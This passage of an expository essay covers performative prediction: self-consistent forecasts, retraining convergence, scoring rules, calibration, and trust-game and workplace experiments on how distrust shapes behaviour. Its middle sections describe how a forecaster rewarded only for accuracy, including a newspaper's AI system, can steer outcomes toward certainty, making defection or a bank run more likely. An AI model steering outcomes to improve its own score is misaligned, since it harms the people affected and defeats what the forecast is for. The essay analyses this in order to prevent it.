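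There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, a forecast of *p* leads to a run with probability *r*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 60% forecast is the least robust. A forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, and one of 70% to a 71.8% chance. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the chance of a run that the last one produced, the forecast will approach 10% from any starting point below 60%, and 90% from any starting point above.

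### Acting only above a threshold

Many organisations don't adjust their treatment gradually. They do nothing until a score reaches some threshold and then act, which makes *r* jump.

Suppose a company closely monitors employees whose forecast probability of leaving is 0.3 or more. In one group of employees, 20% leave if the company doesn't monitor them and 50% leave if it does. A forecast of 0.2 is then self-consistent, because it leads to no monitoring and 20% leave. A forecast of 0.5 is also self-consistent, because it leads to monitoring and 50% leave. Two companies with identical staff could therefore make these two different forecasts, and each forecast would match that company's records. The company forecasting 0.5 could reduce departures from 50% to 20% by ending the monitoring, but it couldn't learn this from its records.

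Now suppose that the action makes default less likely. A bank offers a payment break to borrowers whose forecast probability of default is 0.3 or more, and this lowers their default rate from 50% to 10%. No forecast is self-consistent. A forecast below 0.3 leads to no payment break and a default rate of 50%, while a forecast of 0.3 or more leads to a break and a rate of 10%, so the response function jumps across the diagonal at 0.3 without meeting it.

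The bank can make a forecast of 0.3 self-consistent by tossing a coin to decide whether to offer the break when the forecast is exactly 0.3. The default rate is then (1/2 × 50%) + (1/2 × 10%) = 30%. The bank could get the same result by raising the chance of a break gradually from 0 at a forecast of 0.25 to 1 at 0.35, which would make *r* continuous.

Either way, the bank obtains a correct forecast by withholding help from half of the borrowers. If payment breaks are cheap, it should offer one to everybody and accept that 10% will default. The bank could see this directly from two forecasts, 50% default without a break and 10% with one.

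### Agents who want to prove the forecast wrong

Some agents may react to the prediction for its own sake. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, begins with an ordinary self-defeating forecast. An insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurance agent expects another accident, takes more care and doesn't have one. Scriven then describes a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option they get.

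Such a person can do the opposite of any prediction they hear. Scriven also claims that keeping the prediction secret doesn't help. Suppose the person knows everything the predictor knows about them and has time to work through it before choosing. If that information implies that they will stay in their job, they can work this out and resign, and vice versa. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all. The person could also choose at random, but with two options the predictor would still be right half the time.

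In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that this argument tacitly assumes both the predictor and the person can finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. Either side can outcalculate a given opponent if it is powerful enough, but it doesn't follow that both can finish when they face each other, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think they can. If the person runs out of time, they can't work out which action to avoid, and the prediction may succeed.

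Their objection concerns hidden predictions. If the predictor reveals the prediction, the other side doesn't have to calculate it and can defy it without intelligence or free will. A lamp could do so if it were wired to switch on whenever a user enters the prediction "off" and to stay off otherwise. Ismael argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that such devices are physically possible even if the laws of nature are deterministic. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish between an observer outside a deterministic universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, and a predictor inside it, whose prediction is one of the causes of what happens.

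Probabilistic forecasts are harder to defy than definite predictions. To defeat every probabilistic forecast, a person needs a rule with a jump, such as always defecting after a forecast below 0.5 and never defecting after any other. Scriven thought a contrapredictive person could falsify probabilistic forecasts by, for example, choosing an option 70% of the time after a forecast of 30%. But that rule, *r*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, is continuous and crosses the diagonal at 0.5, so a forecast of 50% would be correct.

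Few real agents meet Scriven's condition. Someone who resigns purely to surprise their manager must care more about the surprise than about whether they keep the job. Most self-defeating forecasts of defection fail because they prompt precautions that work, as with the bank's payment breaks.

### Repeated retraining

Organisations usually don't know *r*. When a forecast goes wrong, they collect new data and refit the model. Researchers in performative prediction study where this process leads, building on a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and three co-authors.

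Suppose *r*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p* for a bank's borrowers, and the bank starts with a forecast of 50%. It acts on this forecast, and 40% default. It then retrains the model, which now forecasts 40%, and 34% default. The next forecasts are 34%, 30.4% and about 28.2%. They approach 25%, which is self-consistent because 0.1 + (0.6 × 0.25) = 0.25. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 25%.

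In the general theory, a loss function measures a model's mistakes, and performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that result from its own use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on those same data. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. When a model forecasts a single probability and training minimises squared error, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

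Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the condition under which Perdomo and the co-authors of the 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. It is

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity *ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters, and so how precisely the data determine them. The smoothness *β* is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining converges if this ratio is less than 1.

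In the bank's case, let *y* be 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who doesn't, and let the loss be the squared error, (*p* − *y*)². The slope of this loss with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *y*), which changes by 2 for each unit of *p*, so *γ* = 2, and by 2 for each unit of *y*, so *β* = 2. Raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the default rate by 0.06, so *ε* = 0.6. The condition is met because 0.6 < 1, and each round multiplies the distance from 25% by 0.6, as in the calculation above.

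Without the condition, retraining may never settle. The bank with the payment breaks trains its first model on borrowers who had no break and forecasts a default rate of 50%. It then gives everyone a break, observes a default rate of 10%, concludes that the group is safe and withdraws the breaks, after which defaults return to 50%. Each model fits the previous year's data but is badly wrong about the next year. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The company that monitors its staff when the forecast is above 0.3 also has a response function with a jump, but its forecasts settle after one round, at either 20% or 50% depending on the starting forecast.

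The theory also assumes that agents have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. This assumption often fails when trust matters. If a company monitored its employees last year, they may not go back to leaving at the old rate as soon as the monitoring stops.

### Why the most accurate forecast may be the wrong one

With *r*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*, the self-consistent forecast of 25% is exactly right, but a forecast of zero has a lower average squared error even though it is wrong. If the bank forecasts 25%, a quarter of the borrowers default, and each adds a squared error of 0.75². The other three quarters each add 0.25², so the average is (0.25 × 0.5625) + (0.75 × 0.0625) = 0.1875. If the bank forecasts zero, it treats the borrowers well and only 10% default. Each of them adds a squared error of 1 and the others add none, so the average is 0.10.

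The reason is that the average squared error is the sum of two parts:

(*p* − *r*(*p*))² + *r*(*p*)(1 − *r*(*p*)).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true rate. The second measures how uncertain individual outcomes are, which is largest when half the agents defect and zero when all or none do. If forecasts had no effect on what agents do, the predictor could reduce only the first part. A predictor that influences agents can also reduce the second by pushing them towards behaving alike.

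Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of doing well "learning" and "steering". If the bank switched its forecast from 25% to zero, the error on the existing borrowers would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25, a learning loss of 0.0625. The change in the borrowers' behaviour would then lower the error to 0.10, a steering gain of 0.15, which is more than twice the loss.

Steering helped these borrowers only because few of them would have defaulted without it. If defection is common, the easiest way to make agents predictable is to make more of them defect.

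| Response function | Self-consistent forecast | Its squared error | Forecast with the lowest squared error | Its squared error | Defection it causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.6*p* | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.3 + 0.6*p* | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.4 + 0.6*p* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, a predictor optimizing its score forecasts certain defection and raises the actual rate from 75% to 90%. In the third, a forecast of certain defection is self-consistent and free of error, because everybody defects. Forecasting zero would have kept the rate at 40% but scored 0.40, the worst possible score for that response function. Retraining also leads to universal defection here, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone trying to influence the rate.

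The same thing happens in the bank-run example. The average squared error is lowest, at 0.054, when the newspaper's AI system forecasts a run with certainty, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. The lowest average error from a low forecast is about 0.078, with a chance of a run of only about 8%. A newspaper that rewarded its system only for accuracy would therefore be rewarding the forecast that makes the bank likely to collapse.

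This danger depends on how someone chooses the forecasts. Ordinary retraining fits the model to the latest data and treats that data as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for changing it. Comparing forecasts by their results after use creates an incentive to steer. An employer who tries several suppliers of flight-risk software and keeps the one with the best record could select the one whose warnings drive the most people out, even if no supplier intended this.

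Managers can't easily check whether they have made this mistake. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that testing whether a model is stable requires only the data its own use produces, while testing whether it is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under every alternative. Even an optimal model only has the lowest loss, which doesn't measure how good the outcome is unless the loss function counts defections as well as errors.

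### Paying for honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores forecasters so that they expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. Squared error is one example, with lower errors getting better scores. Such rules work when the forecast does not affect the outcome, and several researchers have tried to adapt them for cases where it does.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considered an event with an initial probability *p* and a forecaster who reports *p̂*. The probability then moves part of the way towards the forecast, to *αp̂* + (1 − *α*)*p*, where *α* measures the forecaster's influence. Under squared error, and provided that the influence is below one half, the best-scoring report is

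*p̂* = *p* + *α*(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4*α*),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose *α* = 0.2. For an agent with a 70% risk of defecting, the forecaster should report about 77%, and for one with a 30% risk, about 23%. The forecaster exaggerates in both directions, which makes risky agents slightly riskier and safe ones slightly safer. Only at exactly 50% is there no reason to exaggerate.

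Whether the best-scoring reports move towards or away from 50% depends on how agents react. Chan also examined outcomes that become less certain after a confident forecast, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. In these cases, the best-scoring reports move towards 50%. Someone who doesn't know how agents react therefore can't correct a forecast just by assuming it is exaggerated.

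Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee instead of rewarding accuracy, and adding an audit that is more likely to penalise reports further from the initial probability *p*. Since nothing else the forecaster receives depends on its report, it does best by reporting *p* honestly. But Chan acknowledges that the auditor needs some knowledge of the true probability, which is what the forecaster was hired to supply, and that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm for failing an audit.

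Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists and the forecaster's influence is dampened. If the response function is smooth and drawn at random in a reasonable way, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. A small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, because the first part of the squared error grows slowly at first, while the gain from making the outcome more certain begins at once.

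The error is small if the forecaster has little influence. For squared error and two outcomes, their bound implies that if a 10-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 5 points. If the same change moves the outcome by up to 5 points, the forecast could be wrong by up to 25. So the error is a less serious problem for an analyst whose reports managers rarely read than for one whose reports determine who gets a loan.

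Oesterheld and colleagues also found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Under these rules, the reward for accuracy grows exponentially along the scale of probabilities. A human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI system trained this way might learn to predict well only in the range where the rewards are large. The researchers proved that any rule that gets this close has the same defect. They also proved that with three or more outcomes, such as a loan being repaid, paid late or defaulted on, no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every response function with a given limit on influence.

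Another difficulty is that when several forecasts are self-consistent, the exponential rules favour either the highest or the lowest. In the monitoring example, one version of the rule would reward the forecaster for choosing 50% over 20%. Because the two outcomes are interchangeable in the formula, a designer could swap them to favour less defection, but this means deciding in advance which outcome the forecaster should promote.

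Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead that the forecaster should treat the outcome as fixed when choosing a forecast, and repeat the process as new outcomes arrive. Repeated retraining does this, and prediction markets come close if each trader is too small to move the price much. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts without rewarding anyone for making people more predictable. Which self-consistent forecast they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting point, so a forecast can still cause defection even though the forecaster has no incentive to cause it.

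Another approach, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to make predictors compete. They forecast what would happen under each available action, and a decision-maker then chooses one. A single predictor rewarded for accuracy may misreport to steer that choice. In a zero-sum contest between several predictors, one can gain only what another loses, so none benefits from making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. The decision-maker could also get honest forecasts from a single predictor by sometimes choosing actions at random, but every action, including the harmful ones, would need some chance of being chosen.

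### Forecasts that are always calibrated

A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The 1954 proofs required a continuous response and didn't include a method for finding the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed both limitations by showing that an algorithm that is allowed to randomise can find calibrated forecasts from observed outcomes alone, for any response function, including one with jumps.

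One such algorithm keeps track of its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. If defection has been more common than forecast across all the forecasts it considers, it forecasts 1, and if defection has been less common, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the weighted past errors cancel out. After many rounds, it picks one of its earlier prediction rules at random to make each new forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve it.

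In the example of the bank's payment breaks, this algorithm's forecasts just below 0.3 would be too low, because 50% of those borrowers default, and its forecasts just above 0.3 would be too high, because only 10% do. Its forecasts would therefore settle close to 0.3, with about half on each side. On average, 30% of the borrowers would default, as when the bank tossed a coin.

This is a weak form of correctness, because Perdomo guarantees calibration only for checks that treat nearly identical forecasts in nearly the same way. Anyone who separated the forecasts of 0.299 from those of 0.301 would find a default rate of 50% in the first group and 10% in the second. The algorithm would also leave half of the borrowers without a payment break. A constant forecast of 0.3 would be wrong, but it would get all of them a payment break and have a lower squared error, 0.13 compared with about 0.21.

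Perdomo gives an example in which calibration produces the worst possible score. The probability of the event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Randomising between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25. Forecasting 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01. If the event is defection, a forecast of 0 leads 1% of agents to defect and a forecast of 1 leads 99% to defect. These two forecasts have the same squared error, so whoever uses the forecast has to say which outcome they want.

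Two recent surveys suggest where to begin. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much the predictor knows about the response. A bank that could simulate its customers' reactions in enough detail could test forecasts on the simulation, whereas a bank that knows nothing about those reactions has to learn by changing how it treats real people. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works and propose that organisations assess how strongly a model's predictions influence outcomes and how much harm this could do, then choose the level of technical or human intervention on that basis. They also warn that a model's data can shift for reasons unrelated to its use. If defaults rise after a bank introduces a new model, the cause could be a recession, in which case the bank would be wrong to treat the increase as a point on the curve of *r*.

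## What experiments show when people learn they are distrusted

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which players learn that a partner distrusts them and keeps everything else the same. Outside events such as a recession therefore can't explain why those players behave differently from the rest, and the difference directly measures part of the response function. But the setting is artificial, since most of the players are students who meet once, anonymously, over small sums. They have no job to lose and no shared history, so these experiments tell us more about how people feel about suspicion than about what a suspected employee or borrower has at stake.

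### Telling people what their partner expects

In *Is mistrust self-fulfilling*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) had MBA students at Northwestern University play a trust game called the lost wallet game. The sender can keep $50 or pass it on. If the sender passes it on, the receiver gets $150 and can return any or none of it.

Every student first made a choice as a sender, then predicted how much their receiver would return, and then decided how much to return as a receiver. For a final decision, the experimenters drew senders from the students whose predictions were below $10 or above $70, and showed each sender's prediction to the receiver. So the receivers made the same choice twice, first without knowing the sender's prediction and then knowing that the sender expected either almost nothing or about half.

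Of the 52 receivers, the 24 who saw a low prediction cut their average return from $53.75 to $40.63. If predictions made no difference, a drop this consistent would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.030). The 28 who saw a high prediction raised their average return from $52.14 to $58.29, but this rise could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

The drop in the average return from $53.75 to $40.63 turns the sender's small profit from passing on the $50 into a loss of $9.37. But the pessimists had predicted less than $10, so they were still badly wrong. Reuben and colleagues concluded that mistrust is self-fulfilling, which is true only in the broad sense that the outcome moved towards the prediction.

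The regression puts the gap between the amounts returned by receivers facing low and high expectations at $31.77, compared with $17.66 in the plain averages. It estimates what people would have returned if amounts could fall below zero or rise above $75. The plain averages are a better guide to how much money a sender loses by revealing a doubt.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues had already looked for this effect in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007) and did not find it. They ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In each, a player who could be generous first read their partner's guess.

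- In Stockholm, 84 students each divided 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) between themselves and somebody in another room, who had guessed how much people would give on average.
- In Bergen, trusters could send 50 Norwegian kroner (about $8), which became 250 for the trustee. The 88 trustees who received money read the truster's guess at the most common repayment before deciding on their own.
- Also in Bergen, 44 pairs played a game in which the trustee could either keep everything or accept less and roll a die, which gave the truster a five-in-six chance of a good payoff. A truster who got nothing couldn't tell bad luck from betrayal.

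If people are guilt averse, those who read higher guesses should give more. The correlations between guesses and generosity were −0.075, 0.085 and −0.071. Their average, weighted by sample size, is about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.13. The games differ, so the average is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a strong relationship is unlikely.

Earlier researchers had asked trustees what they thought the truster expected, and found that trustees who named higher figures repaid more. Ellingsen and colleagues argued that this correlation may only reflect the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do.

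Charness and Dufwenberg had used the same die game in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), so the results can be compared directly. In their experiment, trustees who chose to roll thought, on average, that the truster put the chance of their rolling at 54.2%, while those who kept everything thought 39.6%. When Ellingsen and colleagues showed trustees the truster's real guess, this pattern did not appear. The average guess shown was 41.6% for trustees who rolled and 45.7% for those who kept everything.

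Reuben and colleagues replied that the Scandinavian trustees may not have believed the guesses. To keep trusters honest, the experimenters hadn't told them that anyone would see their guesses. The experimenters explained this to the trustees, which could have made a trustee wonder whether the truster had expected the guess to be shown and exaggerated it. At Northwestern, the receivers had made a prediction themselves without knowing how it would be used, so they had little reason to think that the senders had been strategic. Accuracy also paid better at Northwestern, where a perfect prediction was worth $75 if the experimenters happened to pay for that decision. The prizes in Stockholm and the first Bergen experiment were worth about $12 and $8.

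The experiments also differed in how extreme the expectations were, which may matter just as much. The Northwestern senders held extreme expectations, whereas the most common guesses in the first Bergen experiment were that trustees would return 20%, 40% or 60% of the money. If people react only to obvious distrust, a correlation across moderate guesses would be close to zero even though the reaction exists.

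The Northwestern design has its own weakness because it asks people the same question twice, with one new fact in between, which hints that the fact ought to change their answer. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this by asking once. They also showed some players in the first two experiments a random number in place of a partner's guess, and it had no effect. Receivers at Northwestern were therefore probably not just moving towards whatever number they saw, and only 30% of those who changed their return moved to the sender's exact figure.

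Results from twenty-four receivers are weak evidence for a general rule. They make it plausible that an extreme and believable expectation of betrayal lowers repayment, but the 216 decisions in Scandinavia suggest that ordinary differences in how much strangers trust each other have little effect.

It may also help if each side knows what the other cares about. *Disclosure of Belief–Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire to measure how much trustees disliked letting a truster down and how much they wanted to return kindness. In the main treatment, both partners saw the trustee's answers and knew that the other had seen them. Guilt aversion was the most common motive, and behaviour and expectations moved in the direction the theory predicts. This setting resembles a working relationship more than a game between strangers does.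 But a trustee who has just told a partner that they easily feel guilty may repay partly to be consistent with what they said.

### Letting people infer it

Employers rarely say that they expect an employee to cheat, so the employee infers it from hints and may have only a vague idea of what the employer thinks. Bacharach and colleagues tried to measure trust responsiveness under these conditions in Oxford in 2001, with 40 trusters and 40 trustees who each played four times.

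In each round, every truster first stated the probability that their partner, the trustee, would repay. The trustee saw only the average of the three other trusters' probabilities in that session, and used it to guess their own partner's figure. Both then chose at the same time, so the trustee decided whether to repay without knowing whether the truster had trusted them. The experimenters paid trusters for accurate probabilities and trustees for accurate guesses.

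Reporting trusters' confidence indirectly removed the incentive to overstate it, which they might otherwise have done if they thought that confidence makes trustees more honest. Simultaneous choice kept trustees from seeing the money arrive before they decided. They would have taken it as a sign of confidence, and the experimenters would have had few trusters who seemed doubtful to study.

Each trustee played some of the game's three versions. In all three, repaying gave each player £3, while cheating gave the trustee £4.50 and cost the truster £3. The versions differed only in what happened if the truster chose not to trust the trustee.

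| Version | Payoffs if the truster holds back | Trustees who repaid | Estimated repayment if the trustee thinks the truster expects none | Estimated repayment if the trustee thinks the truster is certain of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gratuitous** | truster £0, trustee £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| **Kind** | truster £0, trustee £0 | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| **Needy** | truster loses £1.50, trustee £0 | 52% | 21% | 91% |

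Bacharach and colleagues used this design to separate trust responsiveness from other explanations for repayment. A trustee who dislikes unequal payoffs compares £3 each with a gain of £4.50 for one and a loss of £3 for the other. That comparison is the same in every version, so a dislike of inequality can't explain why repayment rose from 27% to 52%. Neither can Falk and Fischbacher's measure of kindness, which depends on the same payoffs. An older measure by the economist Matthew Rabin compares what the truster's choice gives the trustee with what the trustee could otherwise have had. It can distinguish the kind version from the gratuitous one, but it doesn't explain why repayment rises with the trustee's guess within a single version.

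Kindness mattered only in combination with confidence. When trustees thought the truster expected nothing, they repaid about a fifth of the time in every version. Confidence had no estimated effect in the gratuitous version, where trustees who repaid got only the £3 they would have had anyway. People who gain nothing from an arrangement may find the other side's confidence presumptuous.

The false consensus effect could still explain these results. Bacharach and colleagues argued that if trustees merely projected their own intentions onto their partners, the curve relating intentions to guesses would have been the same in all three versions, and it wasn't. But people might project more strongly when repaying seems the obvious thing to do, which would make the curves differ without any effect of trust. The evidence that the slopes differed between the kind and needy versions was also borderline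 (p = 0.05).

The experiment allowed a better test. Each trustee's report depended on who else was in the session, so it varied for reasons unrelated to that trustee's own honesty. Trustees took the reports seriously, since the reports and their guesses had a correlation of 0.47. But as Ellingsen and colleagues noticed, the Oxford team didn't report whether trustees who saw more optimistic reports repaid more often.

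Expectations and conduct can also fall together because a third factor lowers both. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) doubled the truster's starting money in a trust game. The share of trustees who chose to repay fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, and the share of trusters willing to trust fell from 34.4% to 14.1%. Both sides' beliefs fell by a similar amount. Stringhi attributes the change mainly to trustees' dislike of ending up with less than the truster. An observer who saw only the beliefs and choices could easily have concluded that low expectations had made trustees less likely to repay.

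### Restricting people

People usually learn they are distrusted through a rule or a check. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld gave an agent 120 points and let them pass any number to a second player, the principal, who received twice that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or let the agent choose freely. Agents said in advance how many points they would pass in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices with and without a minimum.

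Agents who care only about points give nothing when they are free to choose and exactly the minimum when one is imposed, so imposing a minimum should help the principal. On average, it left the principal worse off.

| Minimum | Average passed on by free agents | Average passed on under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen by the principal | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10, chosen by the principal | 23.0 | 17.5 |
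| 20, chosen by the principal | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| 10, set by the experimenters | – | 28.7 |

The last row is the most useful for judging the effect of suspicion. These agents faced the same limit as those in the second row, but the principal hadn't chosen it, and they passed on 28.7 points instead of 17.5, so the restriction alone can't explain the poor result. Most of the agents who had reacted badly described the principal's decision as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. This also fits Sliwka's model, in which employees learn nothing about the employer's opinion from a check the employer had no choice about.

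Most principals left their agents free. Those who imposed a minimum tended to expect less from a free agent. In ordinary life, such a principal would have had little reason to reconsider. With a minimum of 5, agents gave an average of 12.2 points, which would have suggested that they needed supervision. The principal would never have seen that the same agents were willing to give an average of 25.1 when left free.

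In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran four replications of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 subjects from different student populations. They again found hidden costs, but these were smaller than earlier estimates and usually too small to make the minimum significantly less effective.

Control can have a hidden cost without causing a net loss. Suppose three agents would pass on 0, 0 and 30 points if left free to choose. The principal imposes a minimum of 10, the first two raise their contributions to 10, and the third takes offence and drops to 15. The hidden cost is 15 points, but the total rises from 30 to 35. Whether the principal gains from control depends on how many people would have given less than the minimum, and this can vary between groups of students even if they all resent control equally.

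In 2020 Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer compared people who played in a laboratory with people who played over the internet, and found that control worked significantly better online. Agents in both settings responded well when a principal chose not to control them, though less so online. Principals often chose the highest level of control, which earned them the most.

Their result could mean that people punish control or that they reward its absence. Comparing controlled agents with agents whom a principal has deliberately left free can't separate the two. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism*, also tested agents whom the principal had no power to fine. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the investor said how much they wanted back. In one treatment, the investor could also threaten to fine a trustee who returned less.

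Trustees returned about 41% of the tripled money when no fine was available, about 30% when the investor threatened a fine, and about 48% when the investor could have threatened one but didn't. Compared with having no fine available, the threat lowered returns by about 11 points, and the decision to forgo it raised them by about 7. An employer who forgoes monitoring can't count on a similar gain if the staff don't know that monitoring was an option.

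The investors chose whether to threaten, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how much they sent. Threats did the most damage when they backed greedy demands and little when the demands were fair. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* similarly reports smaller hidden costs when control follows impersonal rules.

Outside the laboratory, Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets*, gathered data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for the idea that explicit incentives backfire. This weakens the claim that control generally does more harm than good. It is weaker evidence about the effects of suspicion, because the incentives include conditional rewards, and offering someone a bonus for finishing a task needn't suggest that you expect them to cheat.

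### Striking first

Fear, unlike guilt or resentment, could lead someone to attack a partner they wish no harm. To isolate fear, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive Strike*, gave each of two players a button that cost its user a little money, cost the other player much more, and prevented the other from striking back. If neither player pressed the button before time ran out, both kept all their money. Attacking never earned a player money, so the only financial reason to do it was to prevent an attack by the other player.

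Players attacked more often when both they and their opponent had an attack button than when only they had one. A spiteful player would have had at least as much reason to attack a defenceless opponent, so the difference suggests that the extra attacks came from fear.

This result supports one half of the pre-emption mechanism, that people who fear an attack strike first. The experiment didn't test the other half, that learning of a partner's suspicion creates the fear, because players learned only what their opponent was able to do, not what the opponent expected of them.

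### How strongly people react, and which people

Learning that they are distrusted can make people return less, but the effect may be too weak to sustain the distrust. The Northwestern averages imply that each extra dollar of expectation adds roughly 29 cents to the return. This estimate treats the low prediction as $10 and the high one as $70, and assumes that returns rise in a straight line between them. A sender who expected $10 would get $40.63. If the next sender expected that amount and said so, the return would be about $49.60, and the one after that would be about $52.30. Expectation and return would match at about $53, almost the same as the $52.88 that receivers returned on average when they knew nothing about the sender.

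The Oxford estimates are steeper but lead to a similar conclusion. In the needy version, trustees thought on average that the truster put the chance of repayment at 39%. At that level, the fitted curve gives a repayment rate of 52%, matching the observed rate. If trusters had learned the actual rate after each round, and trustees had known this, the curve gives 63% in the next round, then 71%, and eventually about 85%. In the kind version, repayment settles near 39%, close to the observed 40%. Neither curve has a second, lower stable rate at which mutual suspicion could hold repayment down. These figures also assume that the whole relationship is causal, which probably overstates the effect of trust.

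The correction works only if people keep trusting and see the results. At Northwestern, only 25% of the students who expected $10 or less passed the money to their receiver. The other 75% would have learned nothing, however generous their receiver was. In these games, suspicion seems to survive mainly because suspicious people withdraw, and much less because their partners behave as badly as expected.

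The averages also combine people who reacted very differently. Of the 24 receivers who saw a low prediction, 13 returned less than before, 8 returned the same and 3 returned more. Receivers who had returned more earlier tended to make larger cuts. Reuben and colleagues took this as a sign of guilt aversion, reasoning that generous receivers are probably the most sensitive to guilt. But the pattern may partly arise because receivers who were already returning nothing had nothing to cut. Under either explanation, the sender loses most by revealing a low expectation to someone who would have repaid well.

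The 3 receivers who returned more may have wanted to prove the sender wrong or may just have changed their minds, but they are too few to tell. There is better evidence that strong enough control can offset most of the loss from people's reaction against it. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the most damaging restriction was a minimum of 5, which showed distrust but constrained almost nobody. It cut what agents gave by about half compared with agents left free to choose. A minimum of 20 cut it by only 1.3 points, from 26.7, because it forced the least generous agents to give much more.

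## What happens when employers and lenders act on suspicion

Employees and borrowers have much more to lose than students in a trust game. They also deal with the same manager or bank for months, so small changes in treatment can add up. But employers and lenders usually have reasons for their suspicions, so a suspected person who behaves badly might have done so anyway. The most informative field studies therefore find or create situations in which the way an agent is treated is close to random.

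### Cashiers whose managers expected less of them

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) examines such a situation in a French supermarket chain. A computer program assigned shifts to match expected demand. Experienced cashiers could ask for particular hours, but new ones on six-month contracts could not, so they worked under different managers on different days without choosing them. The study covers 204 new cashiers in 34 stores. It classes the roughly 28% with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority cashiers.

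The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words on a screen. Managers scored as more biased if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent" than when French names did. The test measures an expectation of bad work in general rather than a forecast of defection, but an employer would count some of the outcomes, such as missing a shift, as defection.

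Biased managers might also be worse at managing everybody, so Glover and colleagues compared how much minority cashiers' work changed under more biased managers with how much other cashiers' did. When the manager's bias was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about 1 percentage point relative to the others'. This is a large effect, since cashiers missed 1.6% of their shifts on average. The schedules were posted weeks ahead, so cashiers knew which manager they would have.

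Minority cashiers who did come in also worked less under biased managers. They left 3.7 minutes earlier, mainly because they were less likely to stay on after their shift. They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. The lost time cost them about 2.5% of their pay. The true effects may be larger, because people's scores on these tests vary a lot from one occasion to the next.

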